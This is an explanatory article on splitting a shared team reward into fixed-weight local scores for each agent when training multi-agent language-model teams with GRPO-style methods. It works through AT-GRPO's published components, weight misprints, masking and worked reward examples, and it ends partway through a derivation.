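# Splitting a team reward into weighted local scores for each agent in multi-agent language-model training

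## Training a team of language models from one shared reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning can train several language models to do a task together. Each model writes text, an automatic check scores the result, and training adjusts the models' parameters to make text that led to high scores more likely. In the simplest arrangement, every model receives the same score, called the team reward. This shared score gives little information about which model helped, so some designers add a local score for each model, which is a weighted sum of things a program can check, such as valid format or passing tests. The weights are fixed and sum to one. The effect of adding local scores depends on how training from the team reward alone works and where it falls short.

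### A coder and a tester

*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AT-GRPO, the most fully documented design with local scores. In one of its tasks, a coder writes a program for a stated problem, and a tester writes unit tests, which run the program on an input and compare the output with an expected one. In the next turn, both see the earlier code and tests and revise their work. The loop ends when the program passes the tests or after four turns. The team reward is the share of the dataset's reference tests that the program passes.

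The coder and the tester are agents, the participants in the task. An agent's role is the job its prompt describes. A turn is one round in which every agent writes one output. The policy is the language model viewed as a rule for acting, which assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given prompt. A reward is the number that training is meant to increase.

Agents can share one model or each train their own. Under a shared policy, one set of parameters plays every role, with a different prompt for each, and every update uses the text from all agents. Under role-specific policies, each role starts from the same base model but trains its own copy on that role's text alone. Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with Qwen3, a family of open models, at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. On three sets of programming problems, separate copies of the smaller model scored higher than a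 shared policy, by 3.1 points on LiveCodeBench, 1.0 on APPS and 3.0 on CodeContests. With the larger model, the gap narrowed on the first two and vanished on the third. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the smaller model did better with a shared policy (39.6 against 35.2 per cent), perhaps because both mathematical roles require reasoning and so benefit from each other's data. Separate copies can become very different from each other. When the same researchers swapped two trained copies between their roles on a grid-navigation task, accuracy fell from 96 to 6 per cent.

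The choice also affects which parameters a misdirected reward changes. Undeserved credit for a poor test changes only the tester if each role has its own policy, but if the roles share a policy, it also changes the parameters used to write the code.

### The cooperative game

The usual formal description of such a team is a cooperative game called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set it out for language models in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In slightly simplified notation it has these parts:

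- $N$ agents, numbered $i = 1, \dots, N$.
- A state $s_t$, which is everything about the task that matters at turn $t$. No agent sees all of it.
- An observation $o_{i,t}$, the prompt that agent $i$ receives at turn $t$.
- An action $a_{i,t}$, the complete text that agent $i$ writes in response.
- A transition rule, which produces the next state from the current state and everyone's actions.
- A reward $R(s_t, a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{N,t})$, a single number that every agent receives.

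The aim is to find policies for all the agents that together maximize the expected sum of $R$ over the turns. A model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but Liu and colleagues count the whole answer as one action because a reward for a single token would usually mean little.

Zhao and colleagues start instead from a Markov game, in which each agent $i$ has its own reward $r_i$. This allows for local scores but also for conflict, since a policy that raises $r_i$ does not necessarily raise the team's result.

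### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A reward is an answer's score, but training also requires an estimate of what a good score on that problem would be. Older methods train a second network, a critic, to make this estimate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares answers with each other instead of using a critic.

The procedure begins with one prompt. The current policy writes $K$ different answers to it, and a checker gives each answer $k$ a reward $R_k$. The advantage of an answer is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

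$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

Suppose the coder writes four programs for the same problem, and each earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update raises the probability of the first two programs and lowers that of the others. If only one program passes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The passing program then receives about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

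The last step limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. Let $\rho_k$ be the probability of answer $k$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_k A_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_k\big)$$

where clip holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$. Once a good answer has become more likely by the factor $1+\varepsilon$, making it likelier still brings no further gain, and the same brake works in the other direction for bad answers. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Liu and colleagues strip the method down for their teams: they subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, and they drop both the clipping and the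 penalty.

The comparison is fair only if all $K$ answers respond to the same prompt. In a team, each agent's second-turn prompt contains what its teammates wrote in the first turn, so the prompts differ between attempts. AT-GRPO therefore forms a separate group for each agent at each turn. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compares whole teams instead. Eight independent teams attempt the same problem, and the formula above gives one advantage per team, which is applied to every token that any member of that team wrote.

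### Why one number is a weak signal

Suppose the coder and the tester make four attempts, and the team succeeds only if the first draft and the tests are both sound. A faulty test leads the coder to break a working draft while revising it. Both agents receive the same advantage.

| Attempt | First draft | Tests | Team reward | Advantage for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | sound | 1 | +1.73 |
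| 2 | sound | faulty | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | faulty | sound | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | faulty | faulty | 0 | −0.58 |

In the second attempt the coder wrote a sound draft, but the update makes it less likely, just as it does the faulty draft in the third. The signal still favors sound drafts on average over the four attempts, at about +0.58 compared with −0.58 for faulty ones, but it can be badly misleading on any single attempt.

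Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove a general version of this in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. Giving every agent the team reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, moves each agent in the direction that improves the team on average. The updates are noisy, however, because each one also reflects random variation in what the other agents do. How much this noise slows learning seems to depend on the size of the team. In their experiments, several models answered school mathematics problems and a router chose which answer to submit. With nine models, training on a signal based on how much worse the team would do without a given agent was faster than training on the shared reward, but with three models there was no clear difference between the two.

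Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent, turn or message contributed to a result. Collecting more records of the team reward alone cannot solve it. For example, two teams might each have two agents who flip fair coins. One team earns a reward of 1 when its first agent flips heads, and the other earns 1 when its second agent does. Both teams earn the reward half the time, so nobody could tell from a list of rewards whose coin counts. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that such pairs of systems exist in general, but their proof concerns only the rewards by themselves. In the coin example, a log that pairs each reward with what every agent did would show whose coin counts, given enough flips.

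A lazy agent contributes little but still receives the shared reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, which predates language-model teams, and traced it to each agent's partial view of the situation. The problem arises in language-model teams too. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that two agents with one shared final reward receive the same learning signal even when one of them adds little or does harm. If the coder solves the problem alone, a tester that wrote one trivial test gets the same positive advantage as the coder.

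When an agent's text has no effect on the result, the shared reward does not steadily push it towards idleness, because its positive and negative advantages cancel over many attempts. But the reward does not push the agent to become useful either. A tester that attempts ambitious tests will get many of them wrong at first, and each wrong test can spoil the coder's work and lower the reward of both. Until its tests are good enough to help, writing trivial ones is safer. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) documents this pattern in a trained pair of language-model agents, where one plans the reasoning and the other carries it out.

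Longer interactions make all of this worse. Two agents over four turns write eight outputs, and all eight receive the same reward. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) likewise notes that the more steps a team takes, the more decisions are judged by a single outcome. Single agents already face this problem. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins such an attempt, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. Zhang's companion survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), says that as the record of an interaction grows, each decision's share of the signal becomes harder to tell from noise. Zhang offers this as an informal observation, with no proof or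 rate, so it doesn't establish the length at which the team reward stops being enough.

### Team reward, local scores or both

A designer can respond in one of three ways, and the first is to keep only the team reward. Liu and colleagues did this with two 3-billion-parameter coding models, one writing a helper function and the other the main function. The team reward combined several checks (structure, syntax, tests passed, and whether the main function used the helper), and both agents received the same total. On problems chosen because they can be divided, the trained pair passed 71.2 per cent of tests, compared with 40.1 per cent for the same two models working side by side without training. On HumanEval, a standard set in which many problems can barely be divided, they found no significant gain in tests passed over a single larger model.

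The strongest case for this option comes from Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*. They trained one 120-billion-parameter model to play a chief executive and up to eight specialists it could hire, and gave every token in the organisation the same advantage, with no estimate of who contributed what. Over 200 updates, the average score on 16 benchmarks, taken across four settings of team size, rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. A noisy signal that is right on average becomes more reliable with more data, and they used a lot of it, with 200 groups of sixteen attempts per update at first and up to 900 groups later. The reward combined the outcome with penalties for malformed and failed tool calls, and for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed.

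The second option is to reward each agent only for its own work. This removes chance variation in its teammates' work from the signal, but it can change the agents' incentives so that they settle on a worse joint choice. Liu and colleagues give a small example in which two agents each choose action 1 or action 2. The team earns 10 if both choose action 1, 7 if they choose differently, and 0 if both choose action 2. Suppose the designer splits the 10 equally, and splits the 7 by giving 6 to the agent that chose action 2 and 1 to the other. When both agents are choosing action 1, either can raise its own reward from 5 to 6 by switching to action 2, which lowers the team's total from 10 to 7. The other agent won't switch too, because its reward would fall from 1 to 0, so the team stays at 7. If the designer instead gives 4 of the 7 to the agent that chose action 2 and 3 to the other, neither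 agent gains by switching away from action 1, and the team stays at 10.

Jha and colleagues ran into this kind of conflict in training. In one of their tasks, four agents each hold a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the full sorted list. Sending a message uses tokens, and the reward falls as token use rises. An agent rewarded only for its own success therefore loses reward by sending a message that helps another agent. Cooperation broke down under individual rewards, which they describe as a social dilemma, while teams with the shared reward learned to exchange the numbers.

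The third option is a mixture, in which each agent receives the team reward together with a local score for its own part. AT-GRPO multiplies the team reward by a mixing coefficient and adds it to each agent's local score. Of the 84 entries in Zhang's survey of multi-agent systems, 15 use a mixed reward, 10 a shared one and 4 an individual one, though Zhang chose the entries by hand and warns against reading the counts as shares of the whole field. The local score is meant to reward a coder for a sound draft even when the tester failed, while the team reward is meant to give both agents an incentive to improve the final result. Whether the mixture achieves this depends largely on what goes into the local score.

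## How a local score is built from weighted components

In AT-GRPO, each agent receives a reward at every turn for the text it has just written. Zhao and colleagues compute the reward of agent $i$ at turn $t$ as

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{t,i}^{\text{loc}}$$

The first term contains the team reward $r_t^{\text{team}}$, and the second is the agent's local score. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much the team reward counts relative to the local score. At $\alpha = 1$, a gain of 0.1 in the local score offsets a loss of 0.1 in the team reward, while at $\alpha = 2$ it offsets a loss of only 0.05. Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and did not tune it. They took the idea of adding the two rewards from earlier multi-agent research outside language models, including work on routing packets through a network.

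The local score is itself a sum. For an agent with $n$ components at a given turn, it is

$$r^{\text{loc}} = m\,(c_1 s_1 + c_2 s_2 + \dots + c_n s_n), \qquad c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n = 1$$

Each $s$ is a component score, a number between 0 and 1 that a program can compute from the agent's output. Some components are yes-or-no checks, such as whether the code compiles, and others are fractions, such as the share of tests passed. Each weight $c$ sets how much its component counts. Weights differ between roles but stay the same throughout training. The mask $m$ is 1 when the information needed for the checks is available and 0 otherwise. When the mask is 0, the local score is also 0 and only the team reward remains.

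### The published components

Zhao and colleagues specify these scores for five tasks, each with two roles. In coding, the roles are the coder and the tester. In mathematics, a reasoner works out the answer in words while a tool agent writes a Python program to compute it, and the two revise their work until their answers agree. The other three tasks are puzzles, namely Sudoku, Plan-Path (finding a route across a grid with walls) and Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares). In these, a tool agent writes code that proposes a solution, and a planner checks it and decides on the final answer. The planner is labelled the reasoner in the reward formulas for Sudoku.

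The team reward differs by task. In mathematics and Sudoku, it is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. In code, it is the share of tests passed. In these three tasks, every turn of an attempt gets the same team reward. In Sokoban and Plan-Path, the reward is recalculated each turn. In Sokoban, it is the share of boxes on a goal. In Plan-Path, it is 1 when the team is at the goal and otherwise the progress made that turn divided by the starting distance. A team that starts eight squares from the goal and gets two squares closer earns 0.25 for that turn, and a turn that takes it further away earns 0.

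The components of the local scores, with their weights, are as follows.

| Task | Agent | Task component | Format and validity components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reasoner | own answer equals the reference answer (0.80) | output follows the required layout (0.20) |
| Mathematics | Tool agent | no weights given | no weights given |
| Code | Coder | share of reference tests passed (0.80) | code compiles (0.10); a few reference tests run without a crash or timeout (0.10) |
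| Code | Tester | share of its tests that a reference solution passes (0.80); ability of the tests to catch bugs (0.80) | tests run, give the same result each time and respect the input and output format (0.20) |
| Sudoku | Reasoner | newly filled cells as a share of all cells (0.80) | valid format (0.10); no duplicate digits in a row, column or block (0.10) |
| Sudoku | Tool agent | every digit entered obeys the rules (0.80) | valid format and values (0.10); no runtime error (0.10) |
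| Plan-Path | Planner | move lies on a shortest path to the goal (0.80) | valid move symbol (0.10); next cell is on the map and not a wall (0.10) |
| Plan-Path | Tool agent | distance to the goal does not grow (0.80) | readable list of moves (0.10); no invalid move (0.10) |
| Sokoban | Planner | move does not trap a box in a corner (0.80) | valid move symbol (0.10); legal step or push (0.10) |
| Sokoban | Tool agent | total distance from boxes to goals does not grow (0.80) | readable list of moves (0.10); no illegal push or collision (0.10) |

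Every role with published weights, except the tester, puts 0.8 on a single component about the task and 0.2 on format and validity. The appendix states these numbers without deriving them, but they are easy to justify informally. An answer that no program can read is useless to the team, so valid format deserves some reward, and early in training it may be the only thing an agent gets right. But format is also easy to learn, and a large weight on it would give high scores to well-formatted answers that fail the task.

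The task components differ in how closely they measure the team's goal. The coder's component is the team's own measure of success, applied to the coder's program. The mathematics reasoner's component is similar. Zhao and colleagues label it "step", but it checks only the answer, not each line of reasoning. A program extracts a number from the text and compares it with the reference, allowing a difference of about one part in a million. A correct answer scores 1 even if the reasoning is faulty, and an answer scores 0 if the program cannot extract a number from it.

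The puzzle components are less closely tied to progress on the task. A Sokoban move that traps no box may not bring any box closer to a goal. In Plan-Path, the tool agent's component measures distance as if there were no walls, while the planner's takes walls into account, so a necessary detour can score 0 for the tool agent and 1 for the planner. An agent can also satisfy these looser components more easily without helping, so giving them a weight of 0.8 is riskier than giving that weight to a test result.

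The planner's components in Plan-Path and Sokoban apply to a single move, but the Plan-Path prompt requires the planner to output a list of moves. The formulas don't specify whether to score only the first move, average over the list or require every move to pass, so anyone reimplementing the puzzles has to choose.

### The tester's weights

The tester's three components have printed weights of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.80. These add up to 1.80, which contradicts the rule that every role's weights sum to one.

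The component that causes the problem measures how well the tests catch bugs. It uses mutation testing, in which a program plants small errors in working code and counts how many of the altered versions fail the tests. The mutation score is the share of versions that fail. Zhao and colleagues divide this score by 0.60 and cap the result at 1, so tests that catch 60 per cent of the planted errors earn full marks.

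The paper's main text describes the tester's reward only as whether a reference solution passes its tests, and doesn't mention mutation. That suggests that the bug-catching component has no weight and the other two have weights of 0.20 and 0.80. But the appendix defines the bug-catching component in detail, and the tester's mask requires mutation reports, which would be odd if the score did not use them. The printed formula for the reference-solution component also contains a stray threshold of 0.60, so this part of the appendix probably has more than one misprint.

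The table shows how the tester's local score for a valid test with the correct expected output depends on the number of planted errors the test catches.

| Reading of the weights | Catches none | Catches 30% | Catches 60% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-catching left out (0.20 and 0.80) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three weights as printed | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| All three weights divided by 1.80 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

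If the bug-catching component has no weight, a trivial but correct test earns full marks, so the local score gives the tester no reason to write a demanding one. With all three weights as printed, demanding tests score higher, but the tester's local score can reach 1.80, while the coder's maximum is 1. The team reward would then make up at most 36 per cent of the tester's largest possible reward, compared with half of the coder's. Dividing the weights by 1.80 brings the tester's maximum back to 1 and keeps the incentive to write better tests, though nothing in the paper indicates that Zhao and colleagues did this.

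The tester is prompted for one new test case per turn. If the score covers only that test, the share of tests that the reference solution passes is either 0 or 1, so a single wrong expected output lowers the tester's score by 0.8.

### A worked example

Suppose the coder's program compiles, runs without crashing, and passes 6 of the 10 reference tests. With the mask at 1, its local score is

$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 1 + 0.80 \times 0.6 = 0.68$$

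If this is also the team's final program, the team reward is 0.6, and at $\alpha = 1$ the coder's total reward is $0.6 + 0.68 = 1.28$.

The pass rate appears in both terms. Writing $p$ for the pass rate, and $b$ and $u$ for the compile and run checks, the total is

$$p + (0.1\,b + 0.1\,u + 0.8\,p) = 1.8\,p + 0.1\,b + 0.1\,u$$

The largest possible total is 2.0, and the pass rate contributes 1.8 of it. The pass rate therefore makes up 90 per cent of the coder's maximum reward, although its local weight is 0.8, while compiling and running make up 5 per cent each instead of 10. With a mixing coefficient of $\alpha$, the pass rate's share is $(\alpha + 0.8)/(\alpha + 1)$, which is 80 per cent only when the team reward is excluded ($\alpha = 0$) and rises to 93 per cent at $\alpha = 2$. To keep the share at 80 per cent when $\alpha = 1$, a designer would have to set the pass rate's local weight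 to 0.6 and give compiling and running 0.2 each.

The tester's local score is based on its own tests, so the program's pass rate affects its reward only through the team reward. If the tester's weights sum to one, the pass rate accounts for at most half of its total reward. With the same $\alpha$, the coder's reward therefore depends almost entirely on passing tests, while the tester's is split evenly between the program and its own work.

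Double counting also limits what the local score can add. Among final programs that compile and run, the coder's total is $1.8p + 0.2$, which ranks them in the same order as the team reward. The local score gives the coder new information in only two situations, one of which is when every program fails every test. The team reward is then 0 for all of them, but a program that runs earns 0.2 and one that does not compile earns 0. This 0.2 bonus is slightly more than the 0.18 that passing one more test out of ten adds to the total.

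The other situation is an early draft, where the team reward is based on the final program but the local score is based on the program written at that turn. If a draft passes 6 of 10 tests and the final version passes 9, the coder receives $0.9 + 0.68 = 1.58$ for the draft and $0.9 + 0.92 = 1.82$ for the final version. If the draft had passed only 2 tests and the final version were the same, the coder would have received $0.9 + 0.36 = 1.26$ for the draft.

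The trouble in the four attempts described earlier, where a faulty test led the coder to break a sound draft, came from early drafts. If a sound draft passes every test and a faulty one runs but passes none, the coder's reward for the first draft changes as follows.

| Attempt | First draft | Tests | Team reward | Coder's local score | Coder's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | sound | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
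| 2 | sound | faulty | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | faulty | sound | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | faulty | faulty | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second attempt looked no better than the third and fourth under the team reward alone, but the local score separates them. This is possible because the dataset includes reference tests that the tester did not write, so a teammate's faulty test cannot lower the draft's score.

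In mathematics, correctness also counts twice. If the reasoner's answer becomes the team's answer, a correct answer earns 1 through the team reward and 0.8 through the local score, again 90 per cent of the maximum. If the reasoner is wrong at first and the team later reaches the right answer, the reasoner's first turn earns at most 1.2, compared with 2.0 if it had been right immediately.

### What weights that sum to one guarantee

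The local score is a convex combination of its component scores, meaning a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. It always lies between the smallest and largest component scores. Because every component lies between 0 and 1, so does the local score. Adding another check to a role cannot inflate its score, since the new check's weight must come from the others.

The weights also make trade-offs easy to see. In the coder's local score, compiling is worth 0.10 and a full pass rate is worth 0.80, so compiling counts as much as 12.5 percentage points of pass rate. A designer who thinks that is too much can lower the weight on compiling. In the total reward, compiling counts as much as only about 5.6 percentage points, because the team reward adds its own points for the pass rate.

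The guarantee covers only the local score. The total ranges from 0 to $1 + \alpha$, so it can reach 2 at $\alpha = 1$, even though Zhao and colleagues' formal description of the game gives each agent's reward a range of 0 to 1. The excess does no harm by itself, and halving the total would restore the range. However, the team reward makes up $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the maximum, not $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the team reward and local score have equal weight, and the agent receives their sum, which is twice their average.

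Nor does the constraint put the components on a common scale. A score between 0 and 1 may be common or rare, and it may move in small steps or in a single jump. The Sudoku reasoner's progress component shows how far apart two components with the same weight can be. It counts the cells that were empty before the turn and hold a digit after it, and divides by all the cells in the grid, including those the puzzle had already filled in. On a standard grid of 81 cells with 30 given digits, only 51 cells are empty, so the component cannot exceed $51/81$, or about 0.63. The reasoner's local score then cannot exceed

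$$0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 \times \frac{51}{81} \approx 0.70$$

even if it solves the puzzle in one turn. With 45 given digits, the ceiling drops to about 0.56. Dividing by the number of empty cells instead would let every puzzle reach 1. The formula also gives no credit for correcting a digit, because the cell was not empty beforehand, so a turn that repairs a full but faulty grid scores 0 on progress.

The tool agent's main component in the same puzzle also has a weight of 0.8, but it is 1 if every digit entered obeys the rules and 0 otherwise, regardless of how many digits there are. If both agents return the same single legal digit, the tool agent gets the full local score of 1.00. The reasoner gets about 0.21, made up of 0.1 for format, 0.1 for having no duplicates, and $0.8/81$ for progress, which is about one per cent of the 0.8 available.

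A component's influence on training depends on both its weight and how much it varies between the outputs being compared. A format check that every output passes adds the same amount to each reward, so comparing rewards within a group cancels it out.

### When the mask is zero

Each role has its own condition for a valid score. Scoring the mathematics reasoner requires a reference answer, and scoring the coder requires compile logs, run logs and test results. Scoring the Plan-Path planner requires a known map and a program that can compute shortest paths. Scoring the tool agents in the puzzles requires execution logs for their code. If the condition is not met, the mask removes the entire local score.

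A mask keeps made-up numbers out of training by setting the local score to 0, but an output that fails every check gets the same score. Suppose a coder's program passes all ten tests but its compile log is missing. Its total at $\alpha = 1$ is 1.0, from the team reward alone, which is less than the 1.28 earned by the program that passed only six. If the log is missing for every program in the comparison, they all lose the local score and none gains an advantage. If it is missing for only one, training penalizes that program as if its answer were worse. A designer could avoid this by leaving outputs with missing data out of the comparison.

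The Sudoku reasoner's mask depends on the agent's own behavior. It is 1 only if the program can read the agent's answer and compute its legality and progress, so an unreadable answer loses the whole local score, not just the 0.1 set aside for format. Readable format therefore matters more than its weight alone would indicate. A designer may well want this, since nobody can judge the progress made by an unreadable answer.

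Zhao and colleagues also define a simpler reward to test how much their results depend on the detailed components. Its team reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure in every task, and its local score is 1 if the agent's output has a valid format and 0 if not. They describe this version as giving positive feedback only when the team solves the task, but by their formula a wrong answer in the right format still earns 1. Since $\alpha$ is unchanged, valid format is worth as much as success. In the detailed version, format was worth 10 per cent of the mathematics reasoner's maximum and 5 per cent of a puzzle agent's, so the simpler reward removes the hints about the task but gives format far more weight.

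### A supplement, not a division

In an exact division of a team reward, the agents' shares add up to the whole. If the team earns 0.6, the coder might receive 0.4 and the tester 0.2, and one share can grow only if the other shrinks or the team earns more. Liu and colleagues used an exact division in the small game where they split 10 points into 5 and 5.

AT-GRPO's local scores have no such link to the team reward. In the worked example, the team earns 0.6 and the coder's local score is 0.68. If the tester has written a valid, correct test and its weights are 0.20 and 0.80, its local score is 1.00, and the two local scores add up to 1.68. If the program had run but passed no tests, the team reward would be 0, but the local scores would still add up to 1.20. Each agent also receives the full team reward, so a team of two receives it twice and a team of seven would receive it seven times.

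When local scores are built from weighted components instead of by dividing a fixed sum, the tester's score can rise without reducing the coder's. The designer also does not have to decide what fraction of a working program is due to the tester, which is often impossible to determine when neither agent could have succeeded alone.

But a local score measures the quality of an agent's work, not how much it contributed to the team's result. A tester that writes a correct test earns the same 1.00 whether the test exposes a serious bug or confirms that a program was already right. Measuring the contribution would require comparing the team's result with what it would have been without that test, as in the signal Ben-Gal and Tong used for their teams of mathematics models. Weighted components require less computation because the team does not have to repeat the task with an agent left out, but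 they provide only indirect evidence of which agents helped.

### Other weighted rewards

Weights that sum to one need not be fixed, and they need not sit beside a separate team reward. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Debate to Equilibrium*, use a different arrangement in a system called ECON. A coordinator model suggests a strategy for a question, several other models answer it without seeing each other's work, and the coordinator combines their answers into a final one. Training leaves the language models themselves unchanged. It adjusts small networks that choose two settings for each answering model: the temperature, which controls how random its wording is, and a penalty for repetition. The reward for model $i$ is

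$$r_i = \alpha_1 r_i^{\text{AL}} + \alpha_2 r_i^{\text{TS}} + \alpha_3 r_i^{\text{CC}}, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 = 1$$

The first component measures how similar the model's answer is to the coordinator's final answer. The second scores its performance on the task, and the third judges the quality of its contribution alongside the other models' answers. (These $\alpha$s are weights on components and correspond to AT-GRPO's $c$, not to its mixing coefficient.)

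The similarity component ties each model's reward to the collective result, but it rewards agreement whether or not the final answer is correct. If the coordinator settles on a wrong answer, a model that gave the right one loses points on this component, and only the other two can compensate. AT-GRPO's team reward avoids this problem because it is based on checking the final result against a reference. ECON's reward does have a tidier range, however. All three components have the same upper limit, and the total has that limit too because it consists only of their weighted sum.

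Xie and colleagues adjust the three weights during training by gradient updates, which change each weight in small steps in the direction that improves some objective. If that objective were simply $r_i$, the updates would shift weight towards whichever component the model already scored best on, because that is the easiest way to raise a weighted average. For example, a model that agreed with everyone but solved nothing would end up rewarded mostly for agreeing. The updates therefore need an objective outside the weighted sum, such as the success of the whole team. Changing the weights also makes scores harder to compare over time, because a rise in a coder's local score may reflect better work or only the new weights.

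Fixed weights that do not sum to one are also in use. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, train pairs of 4-billion-parameter models on tasks that include two set in the game Minecraft. In one of these, a pair has to collect set amounts of wood, stone and iron within four turns. One agent can harvest only wood and the other only stone and iron, so each may see resources that only its partner can use. The reward for a turn is

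$$8.0\,\Delta p + 7.0\,c + 0.1\,u + 0.05\,z + 0.15\,e - 0.1\,w$$

where $\Delta p$ is the increase in the share of the goal collected, $c$ is 1 once the goal is complete, $u$ counts useful messages about resources, $z$ and $e$ reward moving towards and first entering a resource zone, and $w$ counts wasted attempts to extract something. A pair that finishes the job collects 8.0 for progress and 7.0 for completion over the attempt, so a useful message at 0.1 is worth very little by comparison. A pair that gathers 90 per cent of the goal earns only 7.2 for progress and nothing for completion, which gives it a strong reason to finish.

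Penalties are the most visible difference from AT-GRPO. In another task, the pair builds a bridge across a gap, and the largest weight in the formula is a penalty of 12.0 for building next to dangerous pillars, compared with a reward of 5.0 for connecting safe ones. A formula with non-negative weights can still discourage a fault by rewarding its absence, as AT-GRPO does when it gives the tool agent 0.1 for code that produces no runtime error.

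The conversion works whenever every component has a known maximum. In the gathering task, each agent may name at most two extraction targets per turn, so a pair can waste at most four attempts and the penalty is at most 0.4. Ignoring the small bonuses, a designer could replace the penalty with a reward of 0.4 for wasting nothing, then divide all the weights by their sum, 15.4. The result is a convex combination that ranks any two turns exactly as the original does, with weights of about 0.52 for progress, 0.45 for completion and 0.03 for avoiding waste. Requiring weights to sum to one therefore doesn't restrict what a designer can favor. Its main effect is to fix the size of the score, which matters when another term, such as a team reward, is added to it.

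The other difference is that Chen and colleagues give the total to both agents, as Liu and colleagues did with their combination of coding checks. If one agent sends a useful message, its silent partner receives the same 0.1. Breaking a reward into components gives a team earlier feedback on its progress, but it does not distinguish between the agents' contributions. AT-GRPO's local scores provide early feedback and distinguish between agents, because each role has its own components and a program computes them from that role's output.

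## How the weighted score becomes a training signal

Training makes a program with a local score of 0.68 more or less likely depending on how the coder's other programs for the same prompt scored. This comparison can greatly change a component's influence, so a weight of 0.2 sometimes has the same effect as a weight of 1 and sometimes the same effect as a weight of 0.

### From four candidates to an update

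AT-GRPO goes through the agents in order at every turn. For one agent at one turn, Zhao and colleagues give these steps:

1. The agent's model writes $K$ candidate outputs for the same prompt. In the experiments, $K$ was 4.
2. A program computes each candidate's total reward from the team reward and the local score.
3. The algorithm computes the advantages within this group and stores them with all four candidates as training data.
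4. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the agent's actual output. Teammates see it in their next prompts and never see the other three.

After the attempts end, the algorithm updates each model using the stored groups. If both roles share a model, the update pools their groups, but the algorithm has already computed the advantages within each group, so it never compares the scores of the coder's programs with those of the tester's tests. With two agents and four turns, one problem yields up to 8 groups and 32 outputs, and 8 of those outputs make up the team's actual attempt.

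The alternative is to run four complete attempts side by side. Their prompts differ from the second turn on, so a group of outputs with the same prompt would have only one member, whose reward always equals the group's mean. Zhao and colleagues say the fault in applying plain GRPO to a team is that it compares outputs despite their different prompts. With the 8-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO lowered the team's score on CodeContests from 17.6 to 10.3 per cent, while AT-GRPO raised it to 18.1. On Sokoban, plain GRPO reached 30 per cent and AT-GRPO at least 96. Since AT-GRPO changes the grouping and also continues from the best candidate, these results don't show how much each change contributed.

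When training continues from the best candidate, the reward both sets the direction of the update and selects the situations in which the agents practice next. Zhao and colleagues prove that continuing from the best candidate is optimal if a higher reward always comes with an equal or better chance of final success, which is a strong assumption. They also expect this choice to keep a balanced mix of good and bad samples in the training data.

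Selecting the best of four first drafts gives the agents little practice at repairing faulty ones, although repair is the main purpose of a second turn. If half of the coder's first drafts are sound, the best of four is sound about 94 per cent of the time, so in the second turn both agents train almost entirely on sound drafts. In use, the coder writes only one draft, which is faulty half of the time. This gap between training and use narrows as the coder improves.

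Sampling four candidates at every step doesn't have to be slow. On four H100 processors, a single coding agent took about 4 minutes to write its outputs for one round of training and 1 minute to update, while the two-agent team took about 8 minutes to write and 2 to update. In the puzzle games, the team wrote its outputs in 1.5 minutes, compared with 2.8 for the single agent, because it solved the puzzles in fewer turns.

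### Whether candidates share one team reward

In step 2, the algorithm scores each candidate as soon as the agent has written it. But in mathematics, code and Sudoku, every turn gets the same team reward, which depends on the final result. When the coder has written four first drafts, no final program exists yet, and three of the four drafts will never lead to one. The formula for the total reward doesn't specify what team reward each draft should get, because its team term has no index for the candidate.

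Suppose that all four candidates receive the same team reward $R$. Candidate $c$ then has the total $\alpha R + \ell_c$, where $\ell_c$ is its local score, and subtracting the group's mean gives

$$(\alpha R + \ell_c) - (\alpha R + \bar{\ell}) = \ell_c - \bar{\ell}$$

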